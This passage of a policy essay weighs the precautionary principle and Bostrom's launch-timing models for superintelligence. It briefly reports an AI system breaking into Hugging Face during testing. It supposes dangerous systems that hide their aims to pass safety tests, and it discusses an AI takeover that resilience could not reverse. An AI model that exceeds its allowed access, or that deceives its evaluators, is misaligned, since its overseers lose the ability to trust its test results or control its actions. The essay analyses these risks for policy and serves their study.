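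Fixing problems as they arise is usually sensible if people can fix them. Suppose that wrongly allowing a product does only twice as much harm as wrongly delaying a good one, because its maker can recall it. A regulator who minimises expected harm should then block the product only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one third. If the harm would be permanent and a thousand times worse than the delay, a chance of about 0.1% is enough to justify blocking it. A fixed presumption for or against innovation will be wrong in one of these cases.

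More's text takes irreversibility into account, though not consistently. He would discount a harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. A technology with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of damage has an expected harm of 10 units, but if people could adapt to 90% of the damage, that would fall to 1. Extinction would get no discount, because nobody could adapt to it. But the July 2005 version also ranks immediate threats above distant ones and proven threats above hypothetical ones, and gives irreversible harm priority only in the last item of its ranking. Someone could therefore cite More's principle for or against a limit on superintelligence, depending on whether they consider an AI takeover likely or hypothetical.

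Moderate supporters of precaution treat irreversibility as a reason to act on weaker evidence. Max More uses it to rank threats but does not lower the standard of proof. The moderate precautionary view is better on this point, because people who wrongly allow a reversible harm soon get the missing evidence and can act on it, whereas evidence of an irreversible harm may arrive too late to be useful.

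### The paralysis objection

Sunstein has a more fundamental objection to strong precaution than its cost. His argument runs as follows.

1. A strong precautionary principle requires strict regulation of anything that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.
2. In the cases people argue about, strict regulation might itself cause such harm. So might doing nothing, and so might everything in between.
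3. The principle therefore forbids every option, including the regulation it requires.

Sunstein concludes that the precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all", rather than in a bad one. He grants that its supporters could require a minimum of scientific plausibility, which would exclude a single eccentric's fears, but the risks on both sides usually meet that standard.

Regulation can cause harm by preventing something useful. Long trials protect patients from dangerous medicines but also keep good medicines from people who need them. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. In 2001 US officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, 10 parts per billion instead of 50. The change would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would force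 some water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells in places where natural arsenic could reach 700 parts per billion.

People overlook such effects partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes, for instance, attract far more attention than heat waves. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) uses the same habit to explain why groups and nations fear different things. Europeans have been more cautious than Americans about hormones in beef, while Americans have been more cautious about mad cow disease. In each case, the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice because people apply it to the danger they have noticed and ignore the others. Sunstein adds that people mind losses more than missed gains and tend to think of nature as benign.

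It is hard to say which way these habits distort opinions about AI. Films have made a machine takeover easy to imagine, and cures that were never developed don't make the news, so people may be too cautious. But no one has lived through human extinction, so the availability heuristic could also make people underestimate the danger. A psychological explanation of someone's fear is not evidence of how large the risk is.

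The argument is sound against a rule that counts every plausible harm, however small. Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle and thinks they are useful against people who demand certainty before acting. He cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps on global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. For other cases, he recommends considering all the important risks of each option. A regulator who does that and compares the sizes of the risks can act, but she is no longer following the strong principle.

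### Local and global failures

Taleb and colleagues avoid the objection differently in *The Precautionary Principle*, by applying the principle only to risks of ruin. A delay in approving a medicine may kill people, but it doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. If only one option could end in ruin, the principle forbids that option and allows the others.

Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin needs special treatment because of how people learn. People unaffected by a local failure can see what went wrong and avoid it, but a global failure leaves nobody to learn, so waiting for evidence guarantees disaster if the danger is real. They also warn against inferring safety from small shocks. A coffee cup on a table survives countless minor earthquakes without accumulating damage, and then one large earthquake breaks it.

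The difference matters even for ordinary AI. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each choose a diagnostic system independently, and each system has a 1% chance of a dangerous hidden fault. About ten hospitals will have a faulty system, and the others can learn from them. If all the hospitals buy the same system, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of hospitals with a faulty system is ten either way, but a fault in the shared system leaves no unaffected hospitals to learn from it.

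More and Taleb both favour many small experiments. Taleb and colleagues contrast the internet, which grew through small changes that people tested in use, with an air traffic control project that cost between $3 billion and $6 billion. Its managers abandoned it because they could not evaluate the risks of switching over. Small experiments teach people about superintelligence only as far as weaker systems reveal what a stronger one would do, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much they reveal.

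If refusing to build superintelligence could also end in ruin, the paralysis returns, and people have to compare the two risks. Taleb's point about learning still matters because it explains why they cannot rely on correcting a mistaken comparison later.

### The record of false alarms

If critics are right that precaution often blocks harmless innovations, there should be many examples. Hansen and Tickner looked for them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction.

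They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies first, then those by national agencies, and then individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
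| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| The authorities never regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count discredits many of the critics' stories. But their sample consists of complaints rather than rules, so 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken. The result also depends heavily on how one treats the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real or false, 12.5% were false. If all the undecided cases also proved harmless, false alarms would make up 41% of the 88. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers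 might classify some cases differently.

The definition also leaves out much of what worries Sunstein, because a rule that addresses a real risk can do more harm than good without counting as a false alarm. Not all four false alarms concern restrictions on new technology. In one, US officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return in force. In another, President Ford decided in 1976 to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after an outbreak among twelve soldiers. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some of them died from its side effects, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, so the option value of waiting was smaller than it looked.

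The other two cases, saccharin and food irradiation, are closer to More's complaint. US regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and learned only later that the mechanism did not seem to apply to humans. Hansen and Tickner point out that the scare may have encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Gee likewise argues in *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, that precaution can stimulate innovation. That is a benefit, but the people who develop a substitute could have been working on something else, so it does not show that a mistaken rule is harmless.

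The nitrite case suggests a practical way out of Sunstein's paralysis. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 US officials found an option between a ban and inaction: they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The wider meat industry eventually cut the nitrite left in its products to a fifth of the earlier level without losing the protection against botulism.

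Nobody could compile a table like this for superintelligence. If people don't build it, they may never find out whether it would have been safe, and so whether the warnings were a false alarm. If they build it and it kills everyone, nobody will be left to record the mistake. The review shows that claims of overregulation need checking case by case, but it doesn't estimate how likely warnings about AI are to be wrong.

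### What restrictions have cost

Economists have estimated the harm done by some precautionary decisions, and it can be large. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in a 2019 working paper that people therefore heated their homes less, and that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather over the next four years. They calculated that the accident itself had killed fewer people.

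Germany responded to the Fukushima accident by closing about half of its nuclear capacity. In 2019, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what happened with a model of how the country's power plants would have run without the closures. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity. The researchers estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Even the highest estimates of the benefits of a lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far smaller.

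A country can lack nuclear plants for reasons other than precaution. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975 American electricity companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear plants, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand was growing more slowly than expected. Critics often attribute the long halt in American construction to fear after the Three Mile Island accident, but that accident happened in 1979, after these deferrals. The Japanese and German estimates are better evidence of precaution's effects, since those plants were already running when governments closed them.

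Golden rice is genetically modified to contain a source of vitamin A, and a deficiency of this vitamin can blind or kill children. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay in approving the rice. Using an option value model like the one for the redwood forest, they calculated that the feared harms would have to be at least $199 million a year to make waiting worthwhile.

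That estimate probably blames regulators for too much. It treats golden rice as ready from the early 2000s, although the first version provided little vitamin A and breeders needed years to produce varieties that farmers would want to grow. Taleb and colleagues also object that vitamin A can be supplied in other ways, such as adding it to ordinary food. These alternatives reduce the benefit of golden rice, but they do not show that the rice could cause global ruin. If it couldn't, Taleb and colleagues' own rules call for an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

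These studies show that a well-intentioned restriction can kill people, and that the result depends on what replaces the restricted technology. They are most relevant to AI products with a known record, such as a medical system that has done well in trials. They are much less relevant to superintelligence. German officials could estimate the risk of their reactors from decades of operation, but nobody has operated a superintelligence. A country can also correct an error that costs it a few billion dollars a year.

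### Restricting all AI and restricting superintelligence

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued for an American think tank in 2019 that precaution blocks progress in AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths. The argument has since entered government policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and proposed to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, though it also included plans to test leading models for national security risks.

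Some recent critics are more moderate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. They give two examples, neither involving superintelligence: resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

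A broad restriction on AI could delay benefits such as better breast cancer screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. They did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could have been due to chance. The trial did not show how many lives earlier detection saved, but it is strong evidence of a benefit.

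A rule that required every AI system to be proved harmless before use could keep the mammogram-screening system out of hospitals for years. Sunstein's objection would then apply, because undetected cancers are also a risk to health. A limit on superintelligence alone need not affect the screening system, which is nowhere near surpassing people at nearly every task. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made this distinction. It acknowledged that AI tools could improve health and prosperity, and called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

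The distinction considerably weakens the charge against precaution. People who list the achievements of existing AI as reasons not to restrict superintelligence are counting benefits that the restriction would leave in place. The narrower limit would give up only what superintelligence would add to the benefits of weaker systems. That could still be a very large loss if superintelligence could cure diseases that nothing else can.

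It may also be hard to keep the limit narrow. Nobody can confirm that a system is superintelligent without building it, so a law would have to stop development earlier, perhaps at a threshold of computing power or test performance. A lower threshold would give a wider margin of safety but block more useful systems. Systems that read medical images would probably still be allowed, but general models that help with scientific research might not be, because companies hope to turn their successors into superintelligence.

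A narrow limit could also create substitute risks, because developers could move to a country with weaker rules or continue in secret, where outsiders could not check their work. Whether these risks outweigh the benefit depends on how well governments could enforce the limit together. The limit would also do little about accumulative risk, in which society gradually comes to depend on many systems that are individually harmless.

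### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and colleagues prefer to focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that making models safe or restricting access to them will be enough. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience the most neglected part. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

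They argue that organisations and laws change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the models' capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They therefore recommend studying how to make testing faster and more efficient. If that worked, patients would get some of the benefits people expect from superintelligence without anyone having to build it, so caution would mean giving up fewer benefits.

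Their case depends on the slow parts of society remaining slow. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. This supports their view that AI does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with easily checked answers. But they also expect rapid improvement, and a superintelligence trying to take control would not need a regulator's approval. Resilience, such as better computer security and independent backup systems, might make its attempt less likely to succeed but could not restore human control if it did succeed.

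The argument for resilience is strong for recoverable harms, and it avoids most of Sunstein's objection because resilience doesn't require anyone to give up a useful product. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of essential American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

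Resilience also means giving up some of a technology's benefit. Interim results from the Swedish trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A health service could take the whole saving by training fewer radiologists, but after some years it would be unable to screen women without the system. If it kept enough radiologists in practice to take over again, it would lose part of the saving but could recover from a fault in the software.

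## How the risk of building compares with the cost of delay

Delaying a breast-screening system leads to some deaths, but delaying superintelligence could lead to far more if Bostrom is right that it could cure almost every disease and reverse ageing. He supports his surgery analogy with a series of models that compare those deaths with the chance that a launch kills everyone. In these models he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. In practice, he counts the remaining years of people alive today.

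### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. In November 2026 he gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years, which IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) described as theoretical.

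Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. Launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to reverse, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, each would count double and the limit would rise to 67%.

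The arithmetic is correct, but life expectancy is an average and doesn't show how widely the outcomes can differ. At a 97% risk, people would have an average of 42 years left, made up of a 97% chance of dying immediately and a 3% chance of living for many centuries.

The limit also depends on what happens if a launch fails. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and people could then accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But failure could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used the AI to enslave everyone else. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

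### Choosing a date

Few people want to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom asks how long to wait. Safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, but people die of other causes in the meantime. He cites Binder's very simple 2021 model of this problem.

Let h be the background risk, meaning the chance per year of death from causes other than the launch. Let a<sub>0</sub> be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces this risk at a proportional rate g. The chance of living until a launch t years from now, and then surviving it, is

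e<sup>−ht</sup>(1 − a<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−gt</sup>).

If the AI risk has reached a, a little more waiting raises the chance of a successful launch at the proportional rate ga/(1 − a), and lowers the chance of being alive for it at the rate h. The best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal, which happens when

a = h/(g + h).

People should wait while the AI risk is above this level and launch once it is below.

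A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant background risk of 2.5% a year. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, the highest risk at which the formula favours launching is 0.025/0.125, or 20%. So by this formula, someone who thinks a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone should launch at once. Waiting a year would cut the AI risk by about two percentage points (10% of 20%), but it would also lose about two points, because there is a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success. After that, waiting would lose more than it gained.

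Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live while they wait, which makes a small difference. The table uses this formula to give the best delay, in years, for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| AI risk of a launch today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
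| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

The recommended delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the advice is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

If Irving's estimate of about 50% were the risk of a launch today and it fell by 10% a year, the best delay would be about nine years. Even someone as worried as Irving would then accept a 19% chance of killing everyone.

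These short delays depend heavily on the assumption that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. Most people alive today are not old, so most of their deaths are decades away. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With h at 0.8% and g at 10%, the launch threshold falls from 20% to about 7%, and someone who starts at a 20% risk should wait about ten years. The wait should be slightly shorter because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but a 20% risk may still justify most of a decade's delay, even if only existing people count.

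Nobody knows how fast safety research would reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), interprets Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risk very small without much international coordination. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Cutting the risk from 20% to 1% in two years would mean reducing it by 78% a year. If it fell by 10% a year instead, the same cut would take about 28 years.

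### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Bostrom next considers people who value a year of life less the further away it is. If they discount each year by 3%, 40 more years of life expectancy are worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to two years and eight months.

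Impatience has the opposite effect if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the improvement. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, someone with a 3% discount rate would accept a 20% risk to launch immediately. But they would never launch immediately at a risk above 34%, however good life might become, because a safer launch would give them a better chance of living to enjoy it.

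People may also value extra years less when they already expect a long life. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.26, taken from health economics. At that value, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. Without discounting, the now-or-never limit falls only to 93%.

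He concludes that risk aversion lengthens the best delays without changing the overall picture. That is true with a coefficient of 0.26, but the result is sensitive to the coefficient. At 0.9, 1,400 years would be worth only 1.4 times as much as 40, and the limit would be 30%. Health economists estimate the coefficient from choices about ordinary lifespans, so their estimates are a weak basis for valuing the thousandth year of life.

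### Fast to the harbour, slow to dock

Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up sharply once developers had a finished system to study. Researchers could then examine the real system, run it under restrictions and use its abilities in their own research, rather than work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. He calls this speed-up a "safety windfall" and expects it to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. Progress might be extremely fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slow.

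For example, suppose a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone if its developers deploy it at once. Studying it first reduces the risk at a rate of 90% a year for three months, then 50% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The risk is about 11% after three months and 5.6% after fifteen. Waiting another year would then cut the AI risk by about 0.3 percentage points, while other causes of death, at 2.5% a year, would lower a person's chance of survival by more than two points. The developers should therefore pause for fifteen months, which raises a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 80% to 91%.

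If progress on safety is faster just after the system is finished than before, it can make sense to build it sooner and then pause for some of the time saved. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice assumes that most of the danger begins when a company deploys the system. But an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face during testing. If half of the 20% risk arose as soon as the finished system existed, before anyone had studied it, a pause could reduce only the other half. Speeding up would bring that moment sooner and leave less time to use weaker systems to prepare for it.

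Racing also makes a later pause harder, because a company that has rushed to build a system may have rivals just behind it. Bostrom accepts that strong competition leaves less room for a pause and that the leading developer is probably a few months ahead. In the example, a company that could pause for only three months would deploy at a risk of 11%.

In another model, Bostrom lets developers test the system before deciding. They initially think its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, while one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it fails.

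A plan that bases the launch date on safety test results is clearly better than a fixed date if the tests work as described. But if dangerous systems hid their aims and passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the average risk at 50%, and developers who believed the tests would launch far too early.

### Who counts

People alive today don't all have the same interest in an early launch. With safety progress of 10% a year, the simple formula implies that a seriously ill person with a 10% chance of dying each year should favor launching at any AI risk below 50%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is 0.07%, should for now prefer to wait until the AI risk is below 1%. Bostrom therefore says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay for society.

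Bostrom rejects the view that a human life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so that further years add little. That view would favour the young, who have not yet reached that age, and therefore a later launch. He rejects it partly because old people value their lives so highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence against the view, but it also weakens his claim that the old and sick have little to lose, since these patients valued life highly even in poor health.

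The result changes far more on an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people. The relevant background risk is then human extinction rather than one person's death. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 30 years, until the AI risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The table compares this with the case of an individual whose background risk is 2.5% a year.

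| Delay | AI risk at launch | Chance that an individual lives until the launch and survives it | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 72% | 92% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 47% | 96% |
| 60 years | 0.05% | 22% | 94% |

Both columns use the same estimates of AI risk and safety progress, so someone who wants to launch now and someone who wants to wait 30 years may agree on every technical question and disagree only about whose survival matters.

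During a 30-year delay, about 1.9 billion people would die at the present rate. Cutting the AI risk from 20% to 1% would save an expected 1.5 billion of the eight billion people alive now. On these figures, the case for such a long delay depends on future generations, who could vastly outnumber people alive today. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add ten million years on average. Bostrom himself used this kind of argument in 2003 to show that very long delays could be justified if they lowered existential risk.

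The best delay depends on the assumed background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. A risk of 1% a year would shorten the delay from 30 years to 8, while 0.01% would lengthen it to 53. Even an impersonal view can't justify waiting forever in this model, because a constant background risk would eventually end humanity anyway.

Governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would launch advanced AI once the AI risk fell to 9%, far above humanity's limit of 1%. A breakthrough that suddenly halved the AI risk from 20% to 10% would let that government launch about seven years sooner, but the risk at launch would still be 9%. Safety research can therefore bring a launch forward without making it safer if whoever controls the date accepts more risk than everyone else would.

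Income matters less than length of life in such comparisons. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones asks how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones found that people should tolerate a much greater total risk if AI also lowers mortality.

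In a simplified, one-off choice, the risk of extinction worth accepting for higher income depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income diminishes. Let c be income as a multiple of today's, and suppose life is worth 5 + ln c, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. A tenfold rise in income then increases the value of life from 5 to 7.3, which justifies a risk of up to 32%. If life is instead worth 6 − 1/c, the same rise increases its value from 5 to only 5.9 and justifies a risk of up to 15%. No rise in income would justify more than 17%. Living twice as long at the higher income, however, would double the value to 11.8 and raise the limit to 58%. If people who are already comfortable should accept a large risk at all, it should therefore be for health gains that lengthen life rather than for higher income.

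Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether people live in a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the date and attempts to change it would have other effects.

### Children, humanity and other cures

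A person-affecting view can count people's wishes as well as their years of life. Many people alive now want their children to have long lives and want humanity to continue, and a launch that killed everyone would also defeat those wishes. Bostrom discusses concern for family and thinks it roughly cancels out, because some people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and others want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He mentions wishes about future generations only in a footnote.

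Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as the whole of the rest of their own life as it is now, and thinks humanity would survive without a launch. With no discounting, a successful launch is worth 1,400 + 40 years to them, and no launch is worth 40 + 40. Their now-or-never limit is 94%, barely lower than before, because the 1,400 years are so much larger than the other terms. But with a 3% discount rate, valuing humanity's survival this much lowers the limit from 44% to 28%, and valuing it ten times as much lowers it to 7%. Critics are right that this omission matters, though how much depends on how strongly people hold such wishes and how they value a life of many centuries.

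Another objection is that medicine may advance without superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky lists gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI tools for medical research. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die so that future doctors might revive them. He thinks sick and dying people would probably have a better chance of survival if humanity held back from building superintelligence.

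In the timing model too, such advances would make waiting less dangerous. If medicine reduced the background risk from 2.5% to 0.25% a year, someone facing a 20% AI risk that fell by 10% a year should wait 21 years instead of launching at once. In a similar example from Bostrom, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would bring such a change quickly, because clinical trials take years and new treatments then have to reach billions of people.

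Brain preservation could help sooner if it works. A 50% chance of revival would halve the background risk of death for anyone who used it, and the best delay would rise from zero to about six years. But nobody has yet revived a preserved person, and few people have signed up. Preservation is a reasonable choice for someone who would otherwise be dead, but it is weak support for the claim that a delay would do little harm to the world's eight billion people.

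Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to build superintelligence eventually. They call "now or never" a false choice, because people could take the time to build it properly. This is a good reply to the 97% limit, which compares launching now with never launching. It is less effective against Bostrom's later models, which allow any delay. Someone who put the risk of a launch today at 95%, and expected it to fall by 10% a year, would wait about 15 years under Bostrom's formula. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the starting risk, the speed of safety research and whether people who wait could still launch later.

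Yudkowsky adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Bostrom's models estimate what would be in people's interests, which doesn't show what they would choose.

### Whether a pause would end

All the calculations in favour of waiting assume that somebody launches advanced AI when the wait is over. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, perhaps without any formal decision. People might postpone the launch again each time the agreed date arrived. The people in charge at any given time might be healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of safety research, even as others grew old and died.

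In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Wolajacy (2026) gives an economic version of this fear. Wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving computer chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, and restarting would be difficult. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

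In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a pause in AI development would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also objects that people with this worry treat present society as far more able to act than future society, which could lift the pause whenever it wanted.

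Grace has the better argument about whether a pause would be permanent. AI research went through slumps in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and funding returned both times. Wolajacy also expects chips to keep improving during a slump, which would make a restart cheaper each year. But billions of people would die during a 40-year slump. A pause that humanity can reverse can therefore still be irreversible for many of the people alive when it begins, so the dispute depends partly on whose interests count.

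It is possible to work out how likely permanence would have to be to make a pause a mistake. Take the 30-year delay that raises humanity's chance of a successful launch from 80% to 96%. Let a successful launch be worth 1, extinction 0 and a future without superintelligence v, and let c be the probability that the pause never ends. Pausing is better than launching now if

(1 − c) × 0.96 + cv > 0.80.

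If a future without superintelligence is as bad as extinction, pausing is better only if c, the chance that the pause is permanent, is below 17%. If that future is half as good as a successful launch, c must be below 35%. If its value is 0.85, the figure for present life in the earlier launch examples, pausing is better even if it is certain to be permanent. So wolajacy's conclusion requires both a real chance that the pause would never end and a low value for life without superintelligence.

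Resuming AI development after a pause could also be more dangerous than never having stopped. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms improved during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended, giving people no chance to adapt to intermediate systems. This would reduce the benefit of waiting but might not eliminate it. Suppose a ten-year pause lowered the AI risk from 20% to 7.4%, and the sudden advance then doubled it to 14.7%. Humanity's chance of survival would still be 84%, compared with 80% for launching at once.

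How easily people could end a pause depends on how they enforce it. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause during a panel discussion. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Bostrom has a similar concern about a tightly enforced worldwide ban. Such a ban would be effective because development could not continue in any country, but it would also remove the competition most likely to end it. A loosely enforced ban would be easier to end, but the least cooperative governments might ignore it.

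Some proposals for a pause include a condition for ending it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company unilaterally stop its research on new capabilities and resume training if others don't follow. In the meantime, its staff would move to alignment and products. That partly answers wolajacy, since the company would keep its researchers and continue to earn money. But it would be hard to decide whether others had followed, and Irving acknowledges that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as that about their rivals' intentions.

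Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its advantage to pause, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a pause of a few months would improve safety much only if studying a finished system produces the rapid progress he hopes for. Lifland, who expects the safety work to take many years, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

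## How much risk is acceptable, and who must prove safety

Whoever ends a pause on AI has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that a new model stays within that limit. Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced the same two questions before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

### What the physicists knew before Trinity

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat more air and spread the fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Bethe calculated that this was incredibly unlikely, and another physicist, Emil Konopinski, later studied the problem more thoroughly.

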